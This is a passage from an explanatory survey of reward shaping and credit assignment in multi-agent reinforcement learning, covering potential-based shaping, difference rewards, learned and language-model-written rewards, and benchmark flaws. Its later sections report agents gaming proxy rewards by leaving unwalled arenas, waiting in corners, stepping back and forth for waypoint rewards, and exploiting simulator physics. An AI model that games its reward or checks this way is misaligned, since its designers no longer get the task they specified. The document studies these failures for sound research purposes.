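| Good potential | 5 at the start, 10 in the matching state, 15 after a match | Agents matched in 100% |
| Bad potential | 5 at the start, 10 in the matching state, 15 after a mismatch | Agents matched in 0% and took the safe branch |
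| Bonus that is not potential-based | 5, 10 and 30 on entering the start, the matching state and the mismatch | Agents learned to mismatch |

Agents trained with the good potential were more likely to match after 2,000 episodes than unshaped agents were at any point in training. The bad potential probably worked by drawing agents into mismatches while they explored. Each mismatch carried a penalty of 10, so agent 1 would have learned to avoid the matching state. Agents trained with the bad potential settled on the safe branch after about 10,000 episodes, whereas unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle.

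The other bonus changed the game by making mismatching an equilibrium. Apart from the 5 for entering the start, which agents receive on every route, a mismatch gave 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, a match gave 10 + 10 = 20, and the safe branch gave 9. An agent that switched alone to a match would therefore drop from 30 to 20.

In this tiny experiment, the bad potential did little harm, with the agents getting 9 instead of 10. The theorem does not limit this loss, and the same mistake could do far more harm in a game with a much worse second equilibrium.

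### A potential as an initial belief

The agents in the coordination game used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. After every move, the agent adjusts the Q-value for that move towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on such a learner as changing the numbers in its table before training starts. Take one learner with shaping and a table of zeros, and another with no shaping whose table starts at Φ(s) for every action in state s. After its first move, which earns task reward r, the shaped learner finds its estimate wrong by

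r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the unshaped learner, γΦ(s′) is the discounted value of the best next action and Φ(s) is the old estimate, so its error is the same as the shaped learner's. The errors also match at each later update if both learners have the same experience. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so learners that choose actions by comparing their values behave alike. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several learners by including every agent's actions and rewards in the experience.

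The potential therefore works like an initial belief about which states are good. A single learner that explores enough eventually corrects a wrong belief, so the mistake only slows learning. When several agents learn together, one agent's early behaviour affects what the others experience, so the joint policy they settle on can depend on their initial beliefs.

Even a perfect potential may not help if it does not suit the learner's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true value of each state as the potential on a 25 by 25 grid, so every correct move earned a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every wrong move earned less. Learners whose estimates started at 1 or −1 failed to settle on a good policy within 100,000 training steps. If the estimates start too high, every action earns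 less than expected and the learner has to try them all. If they start too low, the first wrong action the learner tries does better than expected, so the learner keeps repeating it. Learners that started at 0 did well quickly but took a long time to become stable, and starting at 0.01 solved that problem too.

Initial estimates are harder to set when a neural network produces them, so Müller and Kudenko instead suggest adding a constant to the potential in every state except final ones. This raises or lowers the reward for every ordinary move by the same amount. The reward for the last move then includes the correction for all the earlier ones. That correction can push the agent towards or away from every ending, successful or not.

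### Getting the discount factor right

The γ in the shaping formula must equal the discount factor with which the agent learns. Without γ, the shaping reward is the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the agent may do better by never reaching its target. Suppose the agent 4 steps from its target learns with γ = 0.99, has no move limit and earns only 0.5 for arriving. If it walks to within one step of the target and waits there forever, its discounted reward is about 0.74. If it arrives, it loses 0.75 on the last move and ends up with about 0.50, so waiting is better. With γ included, the agent loses 0.0075 on each move it spends waiting, and over time these losses cancel everything it earned by approaching.

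The plain change equals the potential-based reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), and only this remainder can alter which policy is best, which is sometimes what a designer wants. The comfort term of Soualhi and colleagues, described in the previous section, gives a robot −15 times the change in a cost C for being in people's space. For a robot that learns with γ = 0.99, the remainder is a penalty of 0.15C per step. If the term had the potential-based form, it could speed up learning but could not make keeping away from people part of the best policy. Potential-based shaping is therefore unsuitable for adding a preference that the task reward lacks, though it can guide agents to an outcome that the task reward already favours.

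Müller and Kudenko show that even with the correct formula, an agent can lose reward for a small improvement when the potential is positive. For example, with γ = 0.99 and Φ = 1 − d/d₀, a robot that started 4 metres from its target and is now 1 metre away loses reward for any step that brings it less than about 3 centimetres closer. Robots that choose a new action many times a second may take steps that short.

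With a negative potential such as −d/d₀, an agent that stands still instead receives a small bonus, which grows with its distance from the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that this bonus had caused the looping described earlier. They added 1 to the potential so that agents would lose reward for standing still, but some agents still got stuck in loops.

### Where the episode ends

The telescoping sum still contains γᵀΦ(s_T) unless the potential is zero in the last state. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the designer keeps these potentials, the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

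The same omission can create a new equilibrium. Grześ takes the coordination game, ends each episode after the second move and assigns a potential, M, to the mismatch state only. With γ = 1, mismatching then yields M − 10, compared with 10 for a match and 9 for the safe branch, so with M = 30 mismatching becomes an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko's proof covers games that never end, not this case. Their experiment allowed three moves per episode, so the agents still made a move after reaching the mismatch state, and shaping could subtract the potential on that move.

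Researchers treat time limits differently. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it runs out of moves, as do Müller and Kudenko. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential when time runs out. They calculate that with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 moves, the discounted potential left over at the end is at most about 4% of the largest potential. By the same formula, it could reach 82% with a limit of 20 moves, and a pursuer still next to the prey when time ran out would keep most of its reward for closeness.

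Setting the final potential to zero can also reward accidents. If the potential is negative, any move that ends the episode cancels it and earns a positive shaping reward. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, an agent halfway to the goal earns about 0.5 for stepping into the lava, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over the whole episode, dying and succeeding earn the same shaping reward, so stepping into the lava is never the best policy. But straight-line shaping more than doubled the number of deaths early in training. A chase that ends when two pursuers collide could have the same problem if its designers used negative distance as the potential.

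### Changing potentials and limited views

The potential function may change during training, for instance when a program learns it from data. The sum still telescopes if the amount the agent loses on leaving a state equals the amount it gained on entering. If a state had a potential of 3 when the agent entered and the program has since raised it to 5, the formula must still subtract 3 when the agent leaves. Müller and Kudenko note that the best policy then stays the same, but that shaping no longer has the same effect as setting initial Q-values. When a prey moves, the state changes but the potential function does not, because the prey's position is part of the state.

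Agents often see only part of the state. Devlin and Kudenko expect their results to carry over if the potential depends on what the agent observes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar, who calculate the potential from the full map, point out that the potentials cancel along every path, whatever the agent can see, so the guarantee still holds, except for the leftover at the time limit. But the agent has to predict rewards that depend on things outside its view. Shrinking the view from 7 by 7 cells to 5 by 5 did not detectably change the benefit of shaping.

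Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent's potential depend on the observations and actions of all agents. An agent can use information about its teammates during training, but afterwards it acts on its own observations. The researchers built potentials from the relative positions of agents and landmarks in three tasks with rare rewards, set in the same simulated particle world as Simple Tag and Simple Spread. Agents trained with these potentials learned faster and collected more reward than agents trained on the rare rewards alone. They also did better than agents trained with a method that spreads each reward evenly over the steps leading up to it.

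When a potential depends on actions, the shaped Q-values alone no longer rank the actions correctly. In the version that looks one step ahead, the agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). Without this correction, the agent may follow a different policy from the one that maximises the task reward.

### A potential based on the density of agents

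A potential can also describe how a team is arranged. In simulated football, for example, designers have used shaping to keep players apart. Raissouni, Bekhti and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation-Filtered Reward Reshaping*, instead reward agents for staying near one another so that they can share information. Their agents are hunters on a grid that must completely surround a prey to capture it while saving battery power.

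Each hunter's potential is the number of neighbours it can see divided by the area of its view. If a hunter with a 5 by 5 view goes from two visible neighbours to three, and γ = 0.99, it earns 0.99 × 3/25 − 2/25, or about 0.039. If one neighbour then leaves its view, it loses about 0.041.

During the exploration phase at the start of training, however, Raissouni and colleagues discard the negative values. The shaping then rewards progress without penalising retreat, so a hunter can earn the bonus repeatedly by leaving the group and coming back. They also multiply the bonus by 0.9/√(1 + n), where n is the number of times the hunter has successfully worked with its neighbours. This reduces the bonus for hunters that often cooperate, but leaving and returning does not increase n and so does not shrink the bonus.

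After exploration, the density term is potential-based again, but the theorem still does not cover the complete reward because it includes a second extra term. This term averages assessments from up to four neighbours with good reputations. The assessments measure how far each neighbour's latest result differed from its own prediction, and they do not cancel over an episode. The hunters' equilibria may therefore differ from those of the original task.

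On a 13 by 13 grid with 20 hunters and 19 prey, hunters trained with the new method earned 78% more reward than independent Q-learners and 16% more than hunters trained with PED-DQN, an earlier method based on peer evaluation. On a 12 by 12 grid with 23 hunters and 22 prey, captures peaked at 96 with the new method, 90 with PED-DQN and 64 with independent learning. Adding the density term to the reputation system also improved learning, though only in its filtered form. Raissouni and colleagues did not test a density term that kept its negative values throughout, so it is unclear from their results whether discarding those values helped or whether hunters exploited their absence.

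## Choosing who receives the term and how much it weighs

A designer can give a reward term only to the agent that earned it, to the whole team, or partly to both. The designer must also decide how much weight the term gets relative to the task reward. Who receives the term matters for credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result.

### Individual, shared and mixed rewards

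Suppose three drones can watch three areas. Watching area A is worth 6 to the team, area B 4 and area C 2, and a second drone in the same area adds nothing. Drone 1 is at A and drone 3 is at B. Drone 2 can stay parked, join drone 1 or fly to C. An individual reward gives each drone the value of its area, split equally if two drones are there. A shared reward gives every drone the team's total.

| Drone 2's choice | Team total (shared reward) | Drone 2's individual reward | Drone 1's individual reward |
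|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Joins drone 1 at A | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Flies to C | 12 | 2 | 6 |

With the individual reward, drone 2 does best by joining drone 1. This takes 3 from drone 1 and adds nothing for the team, so drone 1 would gain by blocking drone 2. *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that rewarding agents only for their own contributions can make them greedy and discourage teamwork.

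The shared reward favours C, but it also gives drone 2 a reward of 10 for staying parked. Drone 2 could learn that flying to C adds 2, but its teammates' behaviour easily makes this hard to detect. If drone 1 leaves A while exploring, for example, everyone loses 6. The problem grows with team size. If each agent's exploration randomly raises or lowers the total by 1, the combined effect of an agent's teammates has a standard deviation of √(n − 1), where n is the size of the team. That is 2 in a team of five and about 10 in a team of a hundred, while the agent's own effect is still 1.

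OpenAI mixed the two kinds of reward in OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that learned the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions. Each agent controls one character, or hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives hero i's reward as

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where ρᵢ is the reward the hero earned itself, ρ̄ is the team's average and τ is a weight between 0 and 1 that OpenAI called team spirit. If one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, a team spirit of 0 leaves all 10 with that hero. At 0.5, the hero receives 6 and the others 1 each, and at 1 all five receive 2. In the drone example, drone 2 would prefer C to A only if τ were above 0.6.

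OpenAI ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1, because only the team's success matters, but a lower value gave agents clearer feedback on their own skills early in training. In small test runs, agents with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest at first, and those with 0.5 reached the middle skill levels fastest. The researchers expected 1 to work best later on, but the runs stopped far short of the final system's skill, so they did not test this.

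### Difference rewards

A difference reward pays each agent the amount that the team would lose without it:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ).

z describes what all the agents are doing, G is the team's total, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation with agent i removed or replaced by a default. Drone 2 earns 10 − 10 = 0 for staying parked or joining drone 1, and 12 − 10 = 2 for flying to C. Flying to C is still its best choice, as with the shared reward, but drone 2 no longer collects the 10 points its teammates earn.

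The order of agent i's choices stays the same because G(z₋ᵢ) does not depend on what the agent does at that moment. *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) proves this for any number of agents and objectives, assuming deterministic state transitions. The proof compares rewards for single moves from a given state. Over many moves, an agent can influence where its teammates go, which changes G(z₋ᵢ), so the order of long-run returns could differ.

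A difference reward can also be zero for agents that matter. If drones 1 and 2 are both at A, each gets 0 because the other would still cover the area. Yet the team loses 6 if both leave. Similarly, if a task needs two agents, the first to arrive gets nothing. The Shapley value, from game theory, solves the problem at A by averaging an agent's contribution over all the groups it could join. Drones 1 and 2 then get 3 each and drone 3 gets 4, which add up to the total of 10. However, 20 agents can form more than a million groups, so large teams need an approximation.

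Mannion and colleagues tested several rewards on a problem with two objectives. Fifty simulated tourists of two types start on a beach with five sections, and each either stays put or moves once to a neighbouring section. The capacity score adds up x·e^(−x/3) over the sections, where x is the number of tourists in a section, so a section contributes most when it holds three. The mixture score favours sections with equal numbers of each type. Since fifty tourists are far too many for three per section, the best plan for capacity is to crowd most of them into one section and leave exactly three in each of the others.

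An individual reward, here the score of the tourist's own section, undermines this plan. A section scores 1.10 with three tourists and 1.05 with four. A tourist who leaves the crowd to become the fourth earns 1.05 instead of almost nothing, although the team loses 0.05. With a difference reward, that tourist would lose 0.05 by moving.

The researchers counted how many of the best possible trade-offs the tourists found in 50 training runs. These are outcomes in which neither objective can improve without the other getting worse. They also tried a larger version with 100 tourists and a capacity of five per section:

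| Reward | 50 tourists (12 best trade-offs) | 100 tourists (19 best trade-offs) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 12 | 16 |
| Shared, with a potential for the middle section | 10 | 0 |
| Shared, with a potential for spreading out | 1 | 0 |
| Shared | 0 | 0 |
| Individual | 0 | 0 |

In the smaller version, tourists with individual rewards did worse than tourists moving at random on a measure of the quality and variety of the solutions. In the larger version, the potential for spreading out made the shared reward less effective.

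Mannion and colleagues warn that careless shaping can change the goals that agents pursue, citing the bicycle that rode in circles. The potentials in their tests leave the set of best trade-offs unchanged. However, the earlier *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Mannion, Duggan and Howley, 2017) notes that some potentials lead agents to favour one objective over the other. A designer who looks only at a combined score could miss this, because the score can rise while one objective gets worse.

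According to the same paper, difference rewards require knowledge of the whole state, the exact formula for G and a central system that can send each agent its own reward. A simulator that can return to an earlier moment can calculate the difference by running that moment again. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) used this method with four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft in a simulation where fire spreads partly at random over a 64 by 64 grid. At each step, the simulator calculates the spread with every unit's work and again without one unit's work, and that unit's reward is the burning it prevented.

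Both calculations have to use the same random numbers. When Moghaddasi used separate ones in a test, the variance of the reward was 934 times larger. Almost half of the rewards were negative, although fighting the fire can never increase burning in this simulator.

Moghaddasi compared this reward with three others, training eight teams with each. The individual reward counted the cells that a unit treated in or next to the fire. Another method took each unit's credit from a critic, a neural network that learns to predict the team's return. The burn score measures how long cells burned, averaged over the map, so lower is better:

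| Reward | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Difference | 20.9% |
| Individual | 24.7% |
| Shared | 26.6% |
| Credit from a learned critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward won all eight paired comparisons against each of the other rewards. It is still a proxy, because it counts effects only one step ahead. When a crew digs a strip of bare soil that stops the fire ten steps later, the crew earns nothing at that step for stopping the fire.

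The learned critics predicted the team's return well but assigned credit for it badly. In half of the runs that used them, the policies had stopped changing by the end. Moghaddasi examined four critics from the other runs by replaying each possible action many times to the end of the episode. The critics explained over 90% of the variation in the team's return, yet the credit they gave was at least 9 times too large. The learning algorithm rescales credit, so the size alone may do little harm. More seriously, each critic ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, just as untrained critics did. The replays were too noisy to show the right order.

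Researchers have also tried difference rewards on teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with the result after removing one agent. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) identifies a flaw in this comparison. In its system, a final agent assembles a medical report from several agents' contributions. Removing one contribution gives the final agent an input unlike those it usually sees. The difference therefore depends on both the value of the missing contribution and how well the final agent handles its absence.

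### Weights set by hand

OpenAI Five's reward had more than 20 hand-set weights, and some make sense only in combination. For example, killing an enemy hero had a weight of −0.6. A kill also brings gold and experience, which had positive weights, so the negative weight only reduced a total that would otherwise have been too high.

Each hero received a reward of 5 for winning and 6 for destroying one of the enemy's barracks. But OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so after 20 minutes destroying a barracks earned only 2.16. Heroes grow stronger and collect more reward as a match goes on, so without this correction training would have concentrated on the later stages. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so a reward for one team lowered the other's.

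Hand-set terms can remain in the reward after they stop being useful. At one stage, the five agents kept moving as a group in one of the map's three lanes, which gave up resources in the other two. OpenAI assigned heroes to lanes and subtracted 0.15 from the reward for every second a hero spent in the wrong one. A later test showed little benefit from the rule. In another test, OpenAI removed all the intermediate rewards and trained agents only on winning and losing. These agents learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but they needed much more training than agents with the full reward.

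OpenAI judged its agents mainly by a skill rating based on matches against other versions, not by the weighted reward, which can stay the same when play improves. A team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55% of matches against the unaltered version. The weighted reward stayed roughly the same, which the researchers think is why training had not produced the improvement.

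### Fading a term out or searching for weights

A designer can also use a proxy early in training and then gradually reduce its weight to zero, so that agents finish by learning from the task reward alone. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* did this with its reward for shortening the path. Fading out a term does not necessarily undo its effects. In the chase from the opening section, both pursuers trailing the prey would remain an equilibrium after the closeness reward was gone. If the task reward is itself a proxy, its flaws also remain.

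A population search chooses the weights automatically. It trains several teams at once with different weights, drops the lowest-scoring teams, and continues with slightly altered copies of the best. The score must not be the weighted reward, because the search could then raise it by increasing the weights. A designer might use the number of catches instead, but the search would then favour weights that suit the maps and prey used for scoring. If the score is the share of matches won within the population, the chosen weights may work only against those opponents.

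### Learning how to divide or replace a reward

Instead of adjusting a few weights, a neural network can learn to divide the team's reward. Kapoor and colleagues' method, TAR², takes a team's total reward for an episode and divides it among time steps and agents:

rᵢ,ₜ = (agent i's share at step t) × (step t's share) × (total reward).

The steps' shares of the total reward add up to 1, as do the agents' shares within each step. If the total is 10, a step's share is 0.3 and an agent's share of that step is 0.5, the agent receives 1.5 for that step. The network learns the shares by predicting the total reward from what the agents saw and did, including how the episode ended. It also learns to predict each agent's actions, which made training faster and more stable.

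The network is therefore trained to divide the reward so that its predictions add up to the actual total. More than one division can do this. If a football team earns a reward of 10 for a pass and a shot, the network could give all 10 to the passer or all 10 to the shooter, and the sum would be right either way. Moghaddasi's critics show that this kind of error can occur in practice.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that their method, TAR², is a form of potential-based shaping and so doesn't change which policies are best. But making the shares add up to 1 doesn't guarantee this, because an agent could still gain by increasing its own share of an unchanged total. In three football and three combat scenarios, agents trained with TAR² collected more reward than agents trained with earlier ways of dividing it. The researchers reported reward instead of matches won because reward also reflects partial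 success, so the results don't show how much more often the teams won.

Akella tested whether agents could each learn a reward term of their own, without any central system. Each agent had a small network that used its own observations and actions to calculate an extra reward. The task was Simple Spread with three agents, and training lasted 5,000 episodes of 25 steps. Akella compared these agents with independent learners that had no such network, and with agents trained by MAPPO, a method in which a shared critic sees the whole state during training. According to the paper, all of them also received bonuses for covering landmarks and getting close to them. The averages over three training runs were:

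| Method | Reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learned terms | −24.20 | 0.888 |
| Independent learning | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.273 |

Agents with the learned terms earned about as much reward as independent learners and covered 7.5% fewer landmarks, although the paper's text describes this as a 7.5% improvement. Akella trained the reward networks together with the policies and reports no separate check on whether the extra reward improved coverage.

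Akella concludes that close cooperation requires centralised training. But the agents with the highest reward covered the fewest landmarks, and none of the methods covered even one landmark on average. Akella suggests that the MAPPO agents found better positions overall, but they may instead have done well on a proxy. Distances and collisions can only lower the reward in Simple Spread, so a score above zero must include the added bonuses. The MAPPO agents also had a higher learning rate and more updates per batch of experience. The experiment is evidence against this learned term but is too narrow to establish a general limit on decentralised learning.

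### Learning a reward by ranking behaviour

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, use the task reward only to rank behaviour. Their method takes pairs of 16-step stretches of an agent's experience and notes which earned more task reward. A neural network then learns a reward for every step that puts the two stretches in the same order. If the learned rewards for stretches a and b add up to R(a) and R(b), the model's probability that a is better is

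e^R(a) / (e^R(a) + e^R(b)).

The agents train on the learned reward alone, and the method alternates between training the agents and updating the reward.

Abboud and Gal prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same if the learned reward ranks every possible course of events exactly as the task reward does. The proof also assumes that nothing happens by chance, because with chance the same ranking can lead to different choices. Suppose three outcomes have task rewards of 0, 6 and 10, and learned rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A coin toss between the first and last outcomes is worth 5 on average under either reward. An agent choosing between that coin toss and the middle outcome should take the middle outcome under the task reward, where it is worth 6, but the coin toss under the learned reward, where the middle outcome is worth only 1. In practice, the network also learns the ranking only approximately,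 from a sample of pairs.

In the experiments, 8, 16 or 32 agents moved around a 20 by 20 grid in which 30% of the cells were obstacles. Whenever an agent reached its goal, it received a new one. A path planner marked waypoints on the way to each goal, and an agent earned 0.01 for every waypoint it stepped on. To make the reward sparse, the researchers let it accumulate and gave agents the total every 20 steps. They compared ARMS with the delayed reward alone and with potential-based shaping that ignored the obstacles, and trained ten teams with each method.

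With 16 independently learning agents, the cumulative waypoint reward was 2,156 for ARMS, 1,307 for potential-based shaping and 1,213 for the delayed reward alone. Yet the 16 agents trained with ARMS together reached only about half a goal on average in an episode of 256 steps. Abboud and Gal explain that agents could step back and forth and collect a waypoint reward about half the time. The learned reward then reinforced this behaviour, because the agents' experience contained few better examples.

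More exploration during training partly solved the problem. When the researchers raised the exploration setting from 0.023 to 0.35, the 16 agents reached about 8 goals per episode, although results varied widely. Teams of 32 reached about 30 goals, up from fewer than 3. More exploration sometimes lowered the waypoint reward at the end of training, so the proxy and the true objective could move in opposite directions.

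ARMS uses the waypoint reward to evaluate behaviour, so it shares that proxy's flaws. With the higher exploration setting, ARMS agents generally collected more waypoint reward on 50 unfamiliar maps than agents trained with the other methods, and they had fewer collisions. For example, teams of 32 independent learners had 4.3 collisions per step with ARMS, compared with 7.8 with the delayed reward alone. But the researchers counted the goals reached for ARMS and not for the other methods, so their results do not show whether ARMS helped agents complete more of the task.

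### Having a language model write the reward

A language model can write a reward term as a short program. Earlier systems such as Eureka did this mainly for single robots, revising the program after each round of training. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) applied the idea to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. The cooks earn a reward of 20 for each soup they deliver and nothing for the steps before delivery.

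The language model receives a description of the task and writes four programs that each calculate an extra reward for each cook. Automatic checks reject programs that fail to run properly or behave randomly, and limit the size of the rewards. The researchers then train a new pair of cooks with each program and rank the programs by the reward from soup deliveries alone. The model receives a summary of the results before it writes four more programs. The summary also covers how evenly each program divided the extra reward, whether both cooks tended to receive it at the same time, and how strongly their actions depended on each other.

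The table compares cooks trained only on soup deliveries with those trained on the best program from the second round. It shows the average reward from deliveries:

| Kitchen | Soup reward only | With the written program |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 381 |

Urgun and Gungor report that deliveries in Coordination Ring rose almost 12-fold, from 0.15 to 7.65 per episode, but a rise between those figures would be 51-fold. The 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65, which fits both the 12-fold increase and a reward of 13, with each soup worth 20.

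Because the programs are ranked by deliveries, a program cannot win just by handing out larger bonuses. In this game, deliveries are also close to the true objective. However, the comparison does not show that the language model writes better rewards than a person, because the other cooks had no intermediate rewards. Choosing the best of several programs also favours lucky training runs, and the reported margins of error cover only differences between test episodes. Training several new pairs of cooks with the chosen program would show how much of the improvement was luck.

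## How agents game distance terms during training

What agents learn from a reward formula depends on the rest of the simulator, including the edges of the map, the physics and the behaviour of simulated people. Agents try out all of these during training, and many of the loopholes they find, like many of the fixes, are outside the formula.

### Leaving the arena

In Simple Tag, the prey's top speed is 1.3, the pursuers' is 1.0, and the arena has no walls, hence the penalty for leaving mentioned earlier. If x is the prey's distance from the centre along one axis, the Farama Foundation sets the penalty per step for that axis as follows:

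| Distance from the centre | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 10(x − 0.9) |
| 1.0 or more | e^(2x − 2), but at most 10 |

The penalty reaches its cap of 10 at a distance of about 2.15.

The Farama Foundation's code also contains an optional distance bonus, off by default. When it is on, the prey gains 0.1 per step for each unit of distance from each pursuer, so three pursuers together add 0.3 per unit. Just outside 0.9, the penalty rises far faster than the bonus, so the prey does best to stop at 0.9. Beyond 2.15, the penalty is constant but the bonus keeps growing. If the pursuers remain at the centre and the prey flees along one axis, the bonus overtakes the penalty at about 33 units.

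A standard episode is much too short for a fleeing prey to gain more from the distance bonus than it loses in penalties. In OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*, the original code for Simple Tag, a step lasts 0.1 units of time, so the prey covers at most 0.13 units of distance per step. The default episode has 25 steps, so a prey that starts at the centre and runs the whole time ends up about 3 units away. On the way, it gains about 11 from the distance bonus and loses about 108 in penalties.

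Even if a designer allows longer episodes, fleeing takes a long time to produce a net gain in reward. The prey passes 33 units after about 260 steps and needs about 500 steps in total to make up its earlier losses. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later gains count for so little that they would not outweigh those losses even in an endless episode. If the pursuers chased the prey, the gains would come even later, because the gap would grow by only 0.03 units per step.

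More pursuers would make fleeing more attractive, because each one adds to the distance bonus while the cap on the exit penalty stays at 10. With 100 pursuers at the centre, a prey would collect about 260 in a standard episode by fleeing along one axis, and about 240 by waiting in a corner of the arena. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026), which tests a learning method with increasing numbers of agents, still relies on the exit penalty in Simple Tag. Anyone who added pursuers in this way and switched on the distance bonus would also need to raise the cap.

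Another solution is to remove the edge. In one setting in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026), an agent that leaves the arena reappears on the opposite side. A distance term in such an arena has to measure the shortest route, including routes across the edge. Otherwise the measured distance could jump by almost the width of the arena when an agent crossed, and a prey could gain reward just by crossing.

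Agents may also leave the play area when their reward contains no distance term. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes teams trained to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Each hider gains 1 per step if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker sees any of them, while seekers receive the opposite. According to the technology site Packt Hub, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving. The paper's reward therefore includes a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside an 18-metre square. Hiding never earns more than 1 per step, so the penalty outweighs it however far the hider runs. In Simple Tag with the distance bonus on, the bonus can exceed the penalty for leaving, because only the penalty is capped.

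### A crowd benchmark without walls

A missing boundary can also make robots look better at a task than they are. In the simulator for CrowdNav++, a method for training robots to move through crowds, the robot has 50 seconds to reach its goal in an area of 12 by 12 metres, which it shares with 20 simulated people. The area has no walls, and the robot can leave it to bypass the crowd without penalty.

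Li and Garcke (2026), in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, found that robots using CrowdNav++ had left the area in 16.1% of the runs in which they reached their goals. The figure was 19.8% for Li and Garcke's own method, PDPO, which plans five moves at a time, and 18.7% for a version that plans one move at a time.

ORCA, a planner that follows fixed geometric rules and does not learn from rewards, also left the area in 31.8% of its successful runs. Avoiding people can evidently push a robot outwards whatever its reward, so the missing wall explains at least part of the effect. It is unclear from the figures how many of the trained robots' exits were due to the reward, so they don't establish that the robots had learned to game it.

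Li and Garcke then added walls, counted touching them as a collision and trained the learning methods again in the walled area. In the table, the third column of figures combines the first two to estimate how many of all runs succeeded without leaving:

| Method | Success, no walls | Successful runs that left | Success without leaving | Success, with walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 87.0% | 16.1% | about 73% | 74.5% |
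| PDPO, one move | 86.2% | 18.7% | about 70% | 73.7% |
| PDPO, five moves | 90.6% | 19.8% | about 73% | 84.7% |

With walls, CrowdNav++ succeeded about as often as it had previously succeeded without leaving. The full version of PDPO succeeded much more often than it had without leaving, so it probably could have stayed inside in many of the runs in which it left. ORCA succeeded in only 47.0% of runs with walls.

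PDPO's lead over CrowdNav++ was also larger with walls, at 10.2 percentage points compared with 3.6 without them. (Li and Garcke's text gives the lead with walls as 11.7 points, but their table gives 84.7% for PDPO and 74.5% for CrowdNav++.) The walls may not explain all of CrowdNav++'s decline, because its 87.0% without walls comes from its original paper, whereas Li and Garcke trained the robots for the walled area themselves.

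### Waiting in a corner

In a square arena, the corners are farthest from the centre, so a reward for distance can lead a prey to move into them. With Simple Tag's distance bonus on and three pursuers at the centre, a prey gains about 0.38 per step in a corner and 0.27 halfway along a side. But a corner also has the fewest escape routes. One hit subtracts 10 from the prey's reward, which is more than it can gain in a corner over a standard episode, so waiting there is worthwhile only if the pursuers are bad at catching it.

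Agents also wait in corners when nothing in their reward depends on distance. Ivanov and Palamas (2022), in *Collective Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained simulated prey that gained 0.5 for eating and lost 1 if a predator caught them. The prey went to a corner and stayed there until the episode ended. Ivanov and Palamas's explanation is that standing still earns 0 without the effort of finding food. They added a penalty of 0.5 for hitting a wall, after which the prey learned to forage and avoid the predator. They also made the prey 20% slower than the predator so that a chase could not circle forever.

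This behaviour is not quite reward gaming, because the prey in the corner settled for a reward of 0 when they could have earned more by foraging.

*Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Tag*, a hobby project by kilojoules, gives a small example of how much such behaviour depends on the opponent. A hider was rewarded only at the end of the game, gaining 6 if it survived and losing 10 if the seeker tagged it. It learned to stay in a corner. The seeker it trained with won only about 20% of games, so the corner seemed safe. Against seekers from other training runs, the hider survived just 7% of the time. A hider trained on the same reward with a different learning algorithm survived 87% of the time. In another version, the hider lost a little reward near walls and gained some for moving. It learned to evade the seeker instead of staying in a corner, but its reward also included distance terms.

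### Exploiting the physics

Some of the hide-and-seek agents' tactics used the simulator's physics in ways the designers had not expected. The hiders first learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million episodes the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" on it to the shelter. This surfing was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves even when they were off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them.

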